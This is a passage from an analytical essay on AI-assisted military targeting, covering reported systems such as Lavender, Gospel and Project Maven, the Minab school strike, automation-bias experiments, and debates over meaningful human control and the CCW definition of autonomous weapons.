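A commander who picks from a ranked list of targets is in the same position as the doctor in version A of the treatment example, while one who is given a single nomination to confirm is in the position of the doctor in version B. She has to approve the target in both cases, but software may already have shaped her understanding of the situation, the list of targets and the plan.

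### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The magazines +972 and Local Call published investigations in 2023 and 2024, based largely on anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. They described a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other sites to bomb, and another called Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, draw on these investigations for several claims:

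- Automation raised the number of targets that the military produced from 50 a year to 100 a day.
- Superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated, and one source compared the work to a factory.
- One source spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male.
- Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with little or no connection to a militant group.

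The claims about output and the factory come from the Gospel investigation, and the claims about 20 seconds and errors come from the Lavender investigation. They should not be read as describing a single office. One person working an eight-hour shift could review 100 targets a day and spend nearly five minutes on each, so that volume alone would not explain a 20-second check.

The Israeli military denied the account of Lavender. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

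The Israeli military's description of Gospel is closer to what the magazines reported. In a 2023 statement on its website, the military said that the system produces recommendations for an analyst, with the goal of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match would mean an acceptance rate of 100 percent, which by itself would not show whether analysts were checking the recommendations.

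In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite a Washington Post investigation and say it is probably incorrect that people had only seconds to decide on a strike. They say the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required. If so, the important choice was the cutoff score for nominating someone. Suppose 1,000 people score above 80 and another 1,000 score between 70 and 80. A commander who lowers the cutoff from 80 to 70 doubles the number of nominations without reviewing a single file, and if the scores are at all informative, the added people are less likely to be militants. An analyst who then spends an hour on each file may remove many mistaken nominations, but the commander's choice of cutoff determines how many there are to begin with.

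A short check can still be careful. The clinicians in Yi and colleagues' study diagnosed most ear images in about three seconds, but the evidence they needed was in the image. If the 20-second account is accurate, the people checking Lavender's targets confirmed only that the target was a man. That does not show whether he belongs to an armed group, so the check could catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman.

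Amoroso and colleagues conclude from the 10 percent figure that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack. But the figure applies to the people Lavender marked, and reviewers may have removed some of them before any strike. Every army also knows that some of its strikes will be mistaken. The conclusion is much stronger if officers skipped checks they had time to make. The magazines' sources allege that they did, and the Israeli military denies it.

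### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

An early use of Project Maven shows how AI can influence a strike without recommending one. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi (2026) describes the strike in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm.

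The software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander separately judged whether the people in it were a threat. Under Gregor Pavlin's distinction between software that describes a situation and software that suggests what to do, the detection would count as description, the safer category. But the three men would probably have driven on unnoticed if the software had not drawn attention to them.

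Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars had been counting alleged US strikes there for years. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version The Intercept published, gives the figures for the two years on either side of Maven's introduction.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
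| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect deadlier strikes.

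Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so one would expect more strikes if it worked as intended. But the rules had changed too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The general who then led US special operations in Africa told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

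The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under them. The changes are too close together to separate their effects, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore don't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, but they are evidence against the claim that it made strikes safer for civilians by enough to offset everything else that changed.

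According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites, the software's first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in its 2026 war against Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude ran inside the system and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

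On that first day, February 28, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website by the time of the attack.

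Journalists have given different accounts of what went wrong:

- The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had relied on outdated information.
- The Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder relays, reported that investigators found two main failures. The military had missed an intelligence analyst's note about changes at the site, and its systems did not share information with each other.
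- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. It also reported that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, as Erfan (2026) relays in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's exact role in the strike remains unclear. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

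The reports are compatible. An AI system could have nominated the building because a database still listed it as military, and a person could have approved it after consulting the same database. According to Semafor, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target without comparing new satellite images with old ones. Such a reviewer could have approved the mistaken recommendation without showing automation bias, because the evidence against it was not in front of her.

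More time would have helped that reviewer only if she had used it to check other sources, such as the school's website. Asking whether the human or the AI was to blame also leaves out the people who should have updated the record and, if press accounts are right, had years to do so.

After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and began to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Software can compare thousands of old and new images for signs such as a new wall or entrance, which analysts would struggle to do by hand. This would be an independent check as long as the software didn't treat the old database entry as correct.

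### No published acceptance rate

No armed force appears to have published how often its officers accept AI-nominated targets. The nearest figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. He said in an interview that during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, AI produced 100 targets a day and Israel attacked half of them. This is not an acceptance rate, because a commander may approve a target but never attack it, for lack of aircraft or because the fighting ends.

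Hudson states in an opinion article that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Even if that is right, the share of nominations that officers accepted can't be calculated without knowing the total number of nominations. If each strike hit one nominated target, officers would have accepted 96 percent of nominations if there were 14,000, but 27 percent if there were 50,000.

The US military may not be able to calculate how often its officers reject AI-nominated targets in some of its operations. In February 2024, it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, then said that Project Maven had helped identify the targets, which Airwars describes as the first such public statement about individual US strikes. Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We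 want to use it for everything’*. If it keeps no record of which targets AI nominated, it cannot count how many its officers rejected or properly investigate those that turn out to be mistakes.

### Experiments on decisions to kill

Without such records, researchers have run simulations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to AI advice that is no better than chance. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again, and finally chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, chosen at random. It said it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants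 that its advice was random.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The last row counts cases in which a participant's use of the missile contradicted their first answer. Some fired at a target they had first called civilian, and others spared one they had first called an enemy. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first called the target civilian, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

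Switching may have been reasonable. Participants were unsure of their memories, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if it was, switching was sensible. Still, the results show that people gave an untested machine the benefit of the doubt, even when a mistake meant killing civilians in the simulation.

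Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found less switching in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answers in 23 percent of all cases with advice. Random advice contradicts a person's answer about half the time, so participants may have switched in up to 46 percent of disagreements. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little knowledge, and fell to 16 percent for those who knew most.

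Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed an estimated 8.3 percent of the wrong AI advice they received, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public barely responded to this.

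This is encouraging, but the cadets were also better at the task. During practice, they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by switching. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they can't prove military training explains it. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

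Their paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice. That figure is probably misleading, because the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, and the groups would have had to reject about 90 percent of the correct advice. The paper seems to count people as rejecting advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

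The experiments so far concern facts, but an AI may also advise on values. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command center. The cadets then had five options in an imaginary war. At one extreme, they could save all the civilians and sacrifice all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths. At the other, they could save all the soldiers and sacrifice all the civilians, with 4 million deaths.

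After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. In the end, 16 of the 30 had returned to their first answer.

The robot was about as persuasive as the person, so the cadets seem to have responded to advice in general rather than to a machine's authority. Some cadets might have changed their minds anyway, because no comparison group was asked to reconsider without advice. Still, nearly half changed their minds when the adviser gave them no new facts and only told them which deaths to minimize. An officer who keeps the final decision may therefore still take her priorities from the system, as a recruiter may take hers from the weights in a ranking.

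### How far the experiments apply

We cannot apply the rates from these experiments to real approvals. The participants were students, cadets and members of the public, and they could not harm anyone. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military procedures. A participant who doubted the robot could not ask for another drone pass or call a colleague, whereas a targeting officer often can. She may also share the decision with analysts and lawyers, any of whom could stop the strike.

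Other differences suggest that real officers might accept more errors. The experiments asked for an opinion before giving the advice, but an officer who receives a nomination may never have formed a view of her own. No superior in the simulations rewarded people for approving more targets. The planted errors were also unusually common (the advice in the aircraft tests was wrong half of the time), which gave attentive participants a chance to notice them. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate, so an officer may be less likely to suspect a bad nomination after a long run of good ones.

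In real incidents, people have erred both by relying on automated systems and by overriding them. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn also blame a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under stress.

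The simulations show that people can defer to bad advice about killing, and the cadets' results suggest that how much they defer varies greatly with the person and the task. An armed force would have to test its own officers to learn how often they defer. It could insert false nominations into a training exercise, where nobody would fire, and compare the officers' decisions with those of officers who saw the same files without AI.

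### Time pressure and volume

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a person may have too little time. Inherent time pressure comes from the situation. A nuclear missile, for example, typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch, whatever software the defenders use. Induced time pressure comes from people, such as superiors who expect staff to keep up with the machine's output.

When time is inherently short, an AI's faster analysis gives leaders more time to think only if it saves more time than they need to check the result. If an AI detects a nuclear launch seven minutes sooner than older methods but its warning takes ten minutes to verify, leaders lose three minutes. They can't skip the check just because the system is rarely wrong. A system that assesses the data once an hour and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 assessments would still raise one about every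 11 years, and real nuclear attacks are rarer than that.

The volume of nominations creates induced pressure, through simple arithmetic:

time per target = number of reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of nominations

If 20 reviewers worked 12-hour shifts, 1,000 nominations in a day would leave about 14 minutes of one person's time for each. With 2,000 reviewers, each nomination could get 24 hours of staff time. These staffing figures are real but come from other operations. Before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven with 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. Many of the 2,000 presumably did work that software now does better. But if some of them also noticed when a file was out of date, reducing the staff removed a check.

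One way to tell the two kinds of pressure apart is to ask what would happen if the reviewer took another hour. In the nuclear case, the missiles would land, and at Barisha, the vehicle would have left, but a fixed building would usually still be there. Commanders still have a reason to strike many fixed targets quickly, because an enemy who survives the first day can hide his weapons and kill people on the second. But that isn't a reason to rush the review. The base at Minab had stood for years, and analysts could have reviewed every building around it before the war began.

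Induced pressure also comes from blame and rewards. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides a system may take the blame if she is wrong, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Mock jurors' judgments gave doctors similar reasons to follow an AI's advice. If superiors also count approvals, as the sources in Gaza allege, an officer who rejects a target loses time and credit and risks blame. She may then approve targets she would have rejected on the evidence alone.

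The two kinds of pressure call for different remedies. Nobody can lengthen a missile's flight, so leaders facing inherent pressure have to decide in advance what evidence they would need before acting. A commander facing induced pressure can hire more reviewers or accept fewer nominations. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. When the pressure is induced, whoever set the pace is largely responsible for any loss of control. Like the driver who knows he has epilepsy, a commander who sends 20 people 1,000 targets a day can foresee that they will miss some errors, even if he can't know which ones.

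## Meaningful human control and the rules on weapons

On the fourth view, the moral difference lies in how well people control the outcome, not in whether the system is said to recommend or decide. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an empty stretch of sea may know exactly what it can hit, and so have more control than an officer who approves every strike but knows too little to control the outcome. Defenders of this view call for meaningful human control, not just a formal power to approve.

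Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted people to have such control over each attack. But the group only briefly explained what made control meaningful, according to Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, on which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, which Wood quotes:

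- **Tracking:** the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** the system's behavior can be traced to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. That person has to know what the system can do and recognize their own responsibility for its effects.

"Moral reasons" here include plain facts, such as that a vehicle is a tank or that a patient has an allergy. We can test for tracking by asking whether the outcome would have changed if one of these facts had been different. Tracing concerns the person who understands the system, who might be its user, or a designer or a manager who set it up months earlier.

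A system can meet one condition without the other. A drug pump might respond to everything that matters about a patient even though everyone who understood it has left the hospital. Or a manager might understand that a pump ignores allergies and install it anyway.

### The four versions again

In the treatment example, the system ranks three drugs. Suppose 3 of every 100 patients are allergic to their top-ranked drug and their records don't mention the allergy.

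If version A is badly run, the doctor picks from the full list but has ten seconds for each patient. She takes the first drug and never asks about allergies, so all three patients get a drug that harms them. This arrangement fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody has told her that the system uses only what is in the record and nobody else at the hospital has thought about what the record leaves out.

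Suppose a hospital prepares carefully for version D, in which the pump delivers the top-ranked drug at once. It uses the pump for only one common infection. A nurse asks every patient about allergies and preferences beforehand, and the software removes any drug the patient cannot or will not take. A senior doctor has tested the system on similar patients, knows how often it is wrong, and answers for the results. Nobody approves individual infusions, but an allergy still changes which drug the patient gets, and the system's behavior can be traced to someone who understands it.

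| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, ten seconds per patient | Fails, because an allergy changes nothing | Fails if nobody considered what the record omits |
| Version A, doctor talks to each patient | Passes for reasons that come up | Passes if she knows the system's limits |
| Version B, doctor talks to each patient but sees one drug | Partial, because she can reject an unsafe drug but may not learn that the patient would have preferred the second | Same condition |
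| Version C, 20 seconds to object | Only for reasons she can notice and act on in time | Passes if she understands both the system and what her silence means |
| Version D, used on anyone | Fails for anything missing from the record | Fails if nobody can foresee how it will behave |
| Version D, limited as above | Passes for reasons the hospital anticipated | Passes through the senior doctor |

A recommender can therefore fail to meet the conditions even when an autonomous system meets them. But even the careful version D responds only to reasons that someone anticipated. If a patient changes his mind as the infusion starts, a doctor in the room could act on that reason even though nobody entered it in advance. An autonomous system is most likely to meet the conditions when the relevant reasons are few and known beforehand, as with a simple infection. It is much less likely to meet them when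 deciding whether to withdraw life support.

The two conditions set no minimum for how many relevant reasons a system must respond to, or for how well the responsible person must understand the system. Whether a hospital meets them could therefore depend on how strictly they are read.

### Too vague or too demanding

Wood complains that the most ardent supporters of meaningful human control often fail to specify what it requires in practice, and that on some readings it amounts to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. In 2016, for example, Human Rights Watch wrote that people should control individual attacks and not just overall operations. A weapon that acts with nobody in or on the loop cannot meet that standard.

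The standard would also rule out some defenses that armies have used for decades, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles without a person's approval. It might even rule out a bomb that splits into several warheads, because the person who launches it cannot foresee the conditions in which each one will strike.

The phrase "in disguise" is unfair to Human Rights Watch, which openly called for a ban, as Wood acknowledges. The complaint has more force against someone who presents human control as a condition for using autonomous weapons, then defines that control in a way no such weapon could satisfy.

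Wood also rejects part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. They concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require or adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood replies that people control many devices that do not respond to moral reasons. Suppose a man sets his office thermostat, forgetting that a visiting colleague has an illness that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's illness, yet the man controls it, and the mistake is his. Similarly, Wood argues that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it but uses it criminally.

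The thermostat example shows that someone can control a device that doesn't understand morality. A defender of tracking can accept this, because a person who remembers the colleague can supply the reason by turning up the heat. The gun is a less helpful example, because the shooter has almost no control over whom the bullets hit, which is what matters morally. If meaningful human control includes firing blindly, it no longer separates acceptable uses of a weapon from reckless ones. Elsewhere, Wood sets a stricter standard, close to the tracing condition, that requires users to understand a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects.

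Many legal standards, such as "reasonable care", need judgment to apply, and official bodies have given meaningful human control some content. This partly answers the charge that it is vague. The US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give them clear feedback on the weapon's status, and to have clear procedures for operators to switch them on and off. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed limits on how long, where and on what scale such weapons operate. An inspector could check whether a weapon shuts down after an hour more easily than whether its operator understands it.

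### Control set in advance

On Wood's account, people can control an autonomous weapon through the limits they set before launching it. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people make the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, meaningful control requires people in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies vehicles by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 10 bulldozers by day, but 20 tanks and 1 bulldozer at night. If the weapon is equally likely to attack any of them, a third of its attacks will hit bulldozers by day and about 5 percent will at night. A commander who knows this can launch it only at night, or add a camera and require all the sensors to agree.

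These limits work only while the commander's assumptions hold. In a 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun warn that a legal assessment made before activation can go out of date, especially over a long period or in a changing environment. If road builders start a night shift, the commander's reason for choosing the night disappears, and the weapon cannot take this into account. Control set in advance is therefore stronger for a one-hour mission than for a week-long one.

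Wood goes further and argues that autonomous weapons can leave people with more control than decision support does. Someone who launches such a weapon has to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits, because there may be no way to call it back. The weapon then extends that person's will. With decision support, the person starts from the machine's recommendation, which frames everything they think afterward. People who simply defer to it have "offloaded" their will, even though they make every final choice, and Wood calls this a difference in kind.

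The comparison is uneven because it sets a careful commander against a careless reviewer. Wood assumes that the people who deploy weapons act in good faith, but a commander in a hurry can launch a weapon with its default settings as thoughtlessly as an officer can press "approve". She might also take the settings from an AI system's advice. People also don't always defer to recommendations, as the bail judges' frequent overrides show. Wood concedes that not all decision support offloads a person's will and that design and training matter, so the difference seems to be one of degree. Wood's argument does show that removing the final approver does not necessarily remove human control.

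### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have nevertheless based their proposed rules on whether a system needs a human approver. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. They have since added rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, in separate agreements called protocols. The CCW now has five protocols, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

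On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on a definition, which Aurel Sari analyzes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It has four parts:

- One or more weapons and technological components operate together.
- The combination is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target.
- It does so in a way that results in loss of life.
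- It can do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The last part of the definition excludes most decision support, because an officer who has to approve each target intervenes before anyone dies. If the pump in the treatment example were a weapon, versions A and B would not meet the definition, but versions C and D would.

A weapon can meet the definition even when a person has carefully prepared its use. Under an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a system still counted if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. So a commander who spends a day limiting where and when a weapon can fire is using an autonomous weapon, while an officer who glances at a target for two seconds and presses a button is not.

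The definition determines which systems the other proposed rules cover. The ICRC (2026) called it the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged states not to narrow it. In the draft that Al-Monitor (2026) described, one of those provisions requires "context appropriate human judgment and control" for systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The expert group now uses that phrase in place of "meaningful human control". According to Wood, the 2025 draft also required a weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

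An officer who approves AI-nominated targets would not have to meet these special requirements. The general laws of war still require her to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions before an attack. But the draft adds no rule about how much time or information she needs.

The boundary is less firm than it looks. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not an integrated part of it, but the two could be said to operate together. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

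On a broad reading, the definition of an autonomous weapon could include software that ranks targets if it sends the list to a drone that fires by itself. The same software would fall outside the definition if it sent the list only to an officer. The classification could determine whether a military has to review the software's legality before using it, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such a review for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear whether decision-support software counts as any of these. The ICRC thinks it should if it is built into a weapon or influences how people use one.

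The word "capable" could also broaden the new definition. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that the same machine can be either kind of system, depending on how its users set it up. Read literally, the new definition would cover the Patriot in both modes, because switching it to manual mode does not remove its ability to fire at an aircraft and kill the crew without a human decision.

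### One set of rules or two

Blanchard and Bruun also compare how the two kinds of system can go wrong. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, where they "execute" decisions that people have made in general terms, while decision-support systems can "inform" people in all four.

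An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter may attack at once, whereas the same error in decision support causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The remedies therefore differ. Those for autonomous weapons include limits on targets, area and duration, and a way to stop the weapon. With decision support, people need to be able to challenge, correct or ignore the output. Restricting a list of targets to one hour's use, for example, would do little to help an officer who cannot check the names on it.

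This is a good reason for at least some separate rules. Another is that decision support includes software for managing supplies and forecasting conflicts, which could overwhelm negotiations about weapons. A third, which Blanchard and Bruun do not emphasize, is that lawyers can fairly easily tell whether a weapon needs a command to fire, but would find it much harder to tell from outside whether the person giving the command had thought about it.

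The argument for common rules begins with operators who stop thinking about what they approve. In the worst case, which Blanchard and Bruun call a "de facto" autonomous weapon, the system officially gives advice, but its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons because no person judges each attack has the same reason to object to this.

Amoroso and colleagues therefore want to extend meaningful human control to decision support. They think human control of weapons should ensure that a person catches failures the machine misses, is accountable for the result, and exercises moral agency. They consider catching failures especially important for decision support. An approver who lacks the time or ability to catch errors provides only the appearance of control, even if she signs every order.

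They adapt the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. As they summarize it, people must be able to assess whether a weapon is limited to lawful targets, and to intervene if necessary. Their parallel requirement for decision support is that people must be able to do four things:

- Assess whether the system's conclusions about the facts are true.
- Form considered and well-informed judgments about its recommendations.
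- Evaluate the likely effects of acting on them.
- Filter the information and advice it provides.

An officer who checks only that a nominated person is male, as one of the magazines' sources described happening in Gaza, could not meet the first of these, but one who has an hour and can order new drone images might meet all four.

Amoroso and colleagues propose three ways to put the requirement into practice. Designers should take account of human limits, for instance by slowing the process when someone must make a grave judgment. Armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach people to question the system as well as operate it.

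The design proposal responds to a tendency that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". An officer sees the targets on a list but has to make an effort to think of what it leaves out. The evidence for training is weaker. Flawed advice still lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, and military training may not explain why the West Point cadets did better than the public.

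The extended requirement also has a gap, because it covers only what people are in a position to do. An officer with an hour for each file can still approve it after two seconds. Planting false nominations in training exercises would close part of this gap and give lawyers more to inspect than whether the officer has a button to press.

Governments could combine these positions in several ways. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options and think the evidence could justify any of them:

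- **Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons.** This would draw on more than a decade of debate. But those talks cover weapons with or without AI, so they might overlook problems specific to AI, and the wider range of software could make discussion superficial.
- **Start separate talks on decision support.** Negotiators could then address its particular problems, at the cost of time, money and possibly contradictory rules for systems such as the Patriot.
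- **Deal with it only as part of military AI in general.** This is the most flexible option, but is likely to produce principles without detailed safeguards.

They recommend that states consider a dedicated process. Amoroso and colleagues want a binding military AI treaty based on extended human control or, if that isn't possible, new rules in national military manuals.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) instead calls for negotiations on a binding treaty governing autonomous weapons. It treats the September text as a sufficient starting point, although the text does not reflect all the progress made in the talks. A treaty built on that text would cover weapons that fire without approval but leave most decision support for later. This may be politically sensible, since even a narrow treaty is hard to agree on. But armies could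 respond by adding human approvers who have no time to think.

Negotiators could reduce that danger without regulating all decision support by specifying that a human "intervention" counts only if the person has enough time and information to reject a target for good reason. The rules would then cover weapons that are autonomous in practice but not software for managing supplies. However, lawyers would have to judge the quality of the approval, and the definition would be somewhat less clear.

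### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

The same boundary was central to a dispute between the US government and Anthropic in February 2026. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the Department of War pressured the company to change its terms of use for Claude. Those terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

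Despite the refusal, Claude reportedly suggested targets in the war against Iran, though the campaign's commander said that humans approved the strikes. This is consistent with a rule against fully autonomous weapons, but whether it also fits Amodei's reason for the rule depends on how many of the AI's errors the approvers could catch.

An unreliable AI can do more harm by recommending targets than it would as an autonomous weapon used on a smaller scale. Suppose it is wrong about 10 of every 100 targets. An autonomous weapon that attacked all 100 would make ten mistaken strikes. A human reviewer who catches seven of the errors reduces the number to three, but one who approves everything leaves it at ten. If the AI's speed increases the number of nominations from 100 to 1,000, even a reviewer who still catches seven in ten errors lets 30 mistaken strikes through.

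Critics such as Amoroso and colleagues argue for this reason that a human approver is not enough. Anthropic's restriction still has some value, because requiring approval gives someone a chance to catch an error, and nobody has that chance once a fully autonomous weapon has selected a target. But the approver needs a real chance to catch errors, which a ban on full autonomy does not ensure.

Amodei's argument would also stop supporting the restriction if AI systems became more reliable than soldiers at identifying targets. Susienka's argument that people deserve a decision from someone who appreciates the stakes doesn't depend on how reliable AI systems are, but it applies just as strongly to an officer who approves names without considering them.

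### The Geneva talks

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, where they had to decide what to do with the expert group's work. The group's previous mandate, from 2023, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The word "instrument" is deliberately open and could mean a binding treaty or a political declaration.

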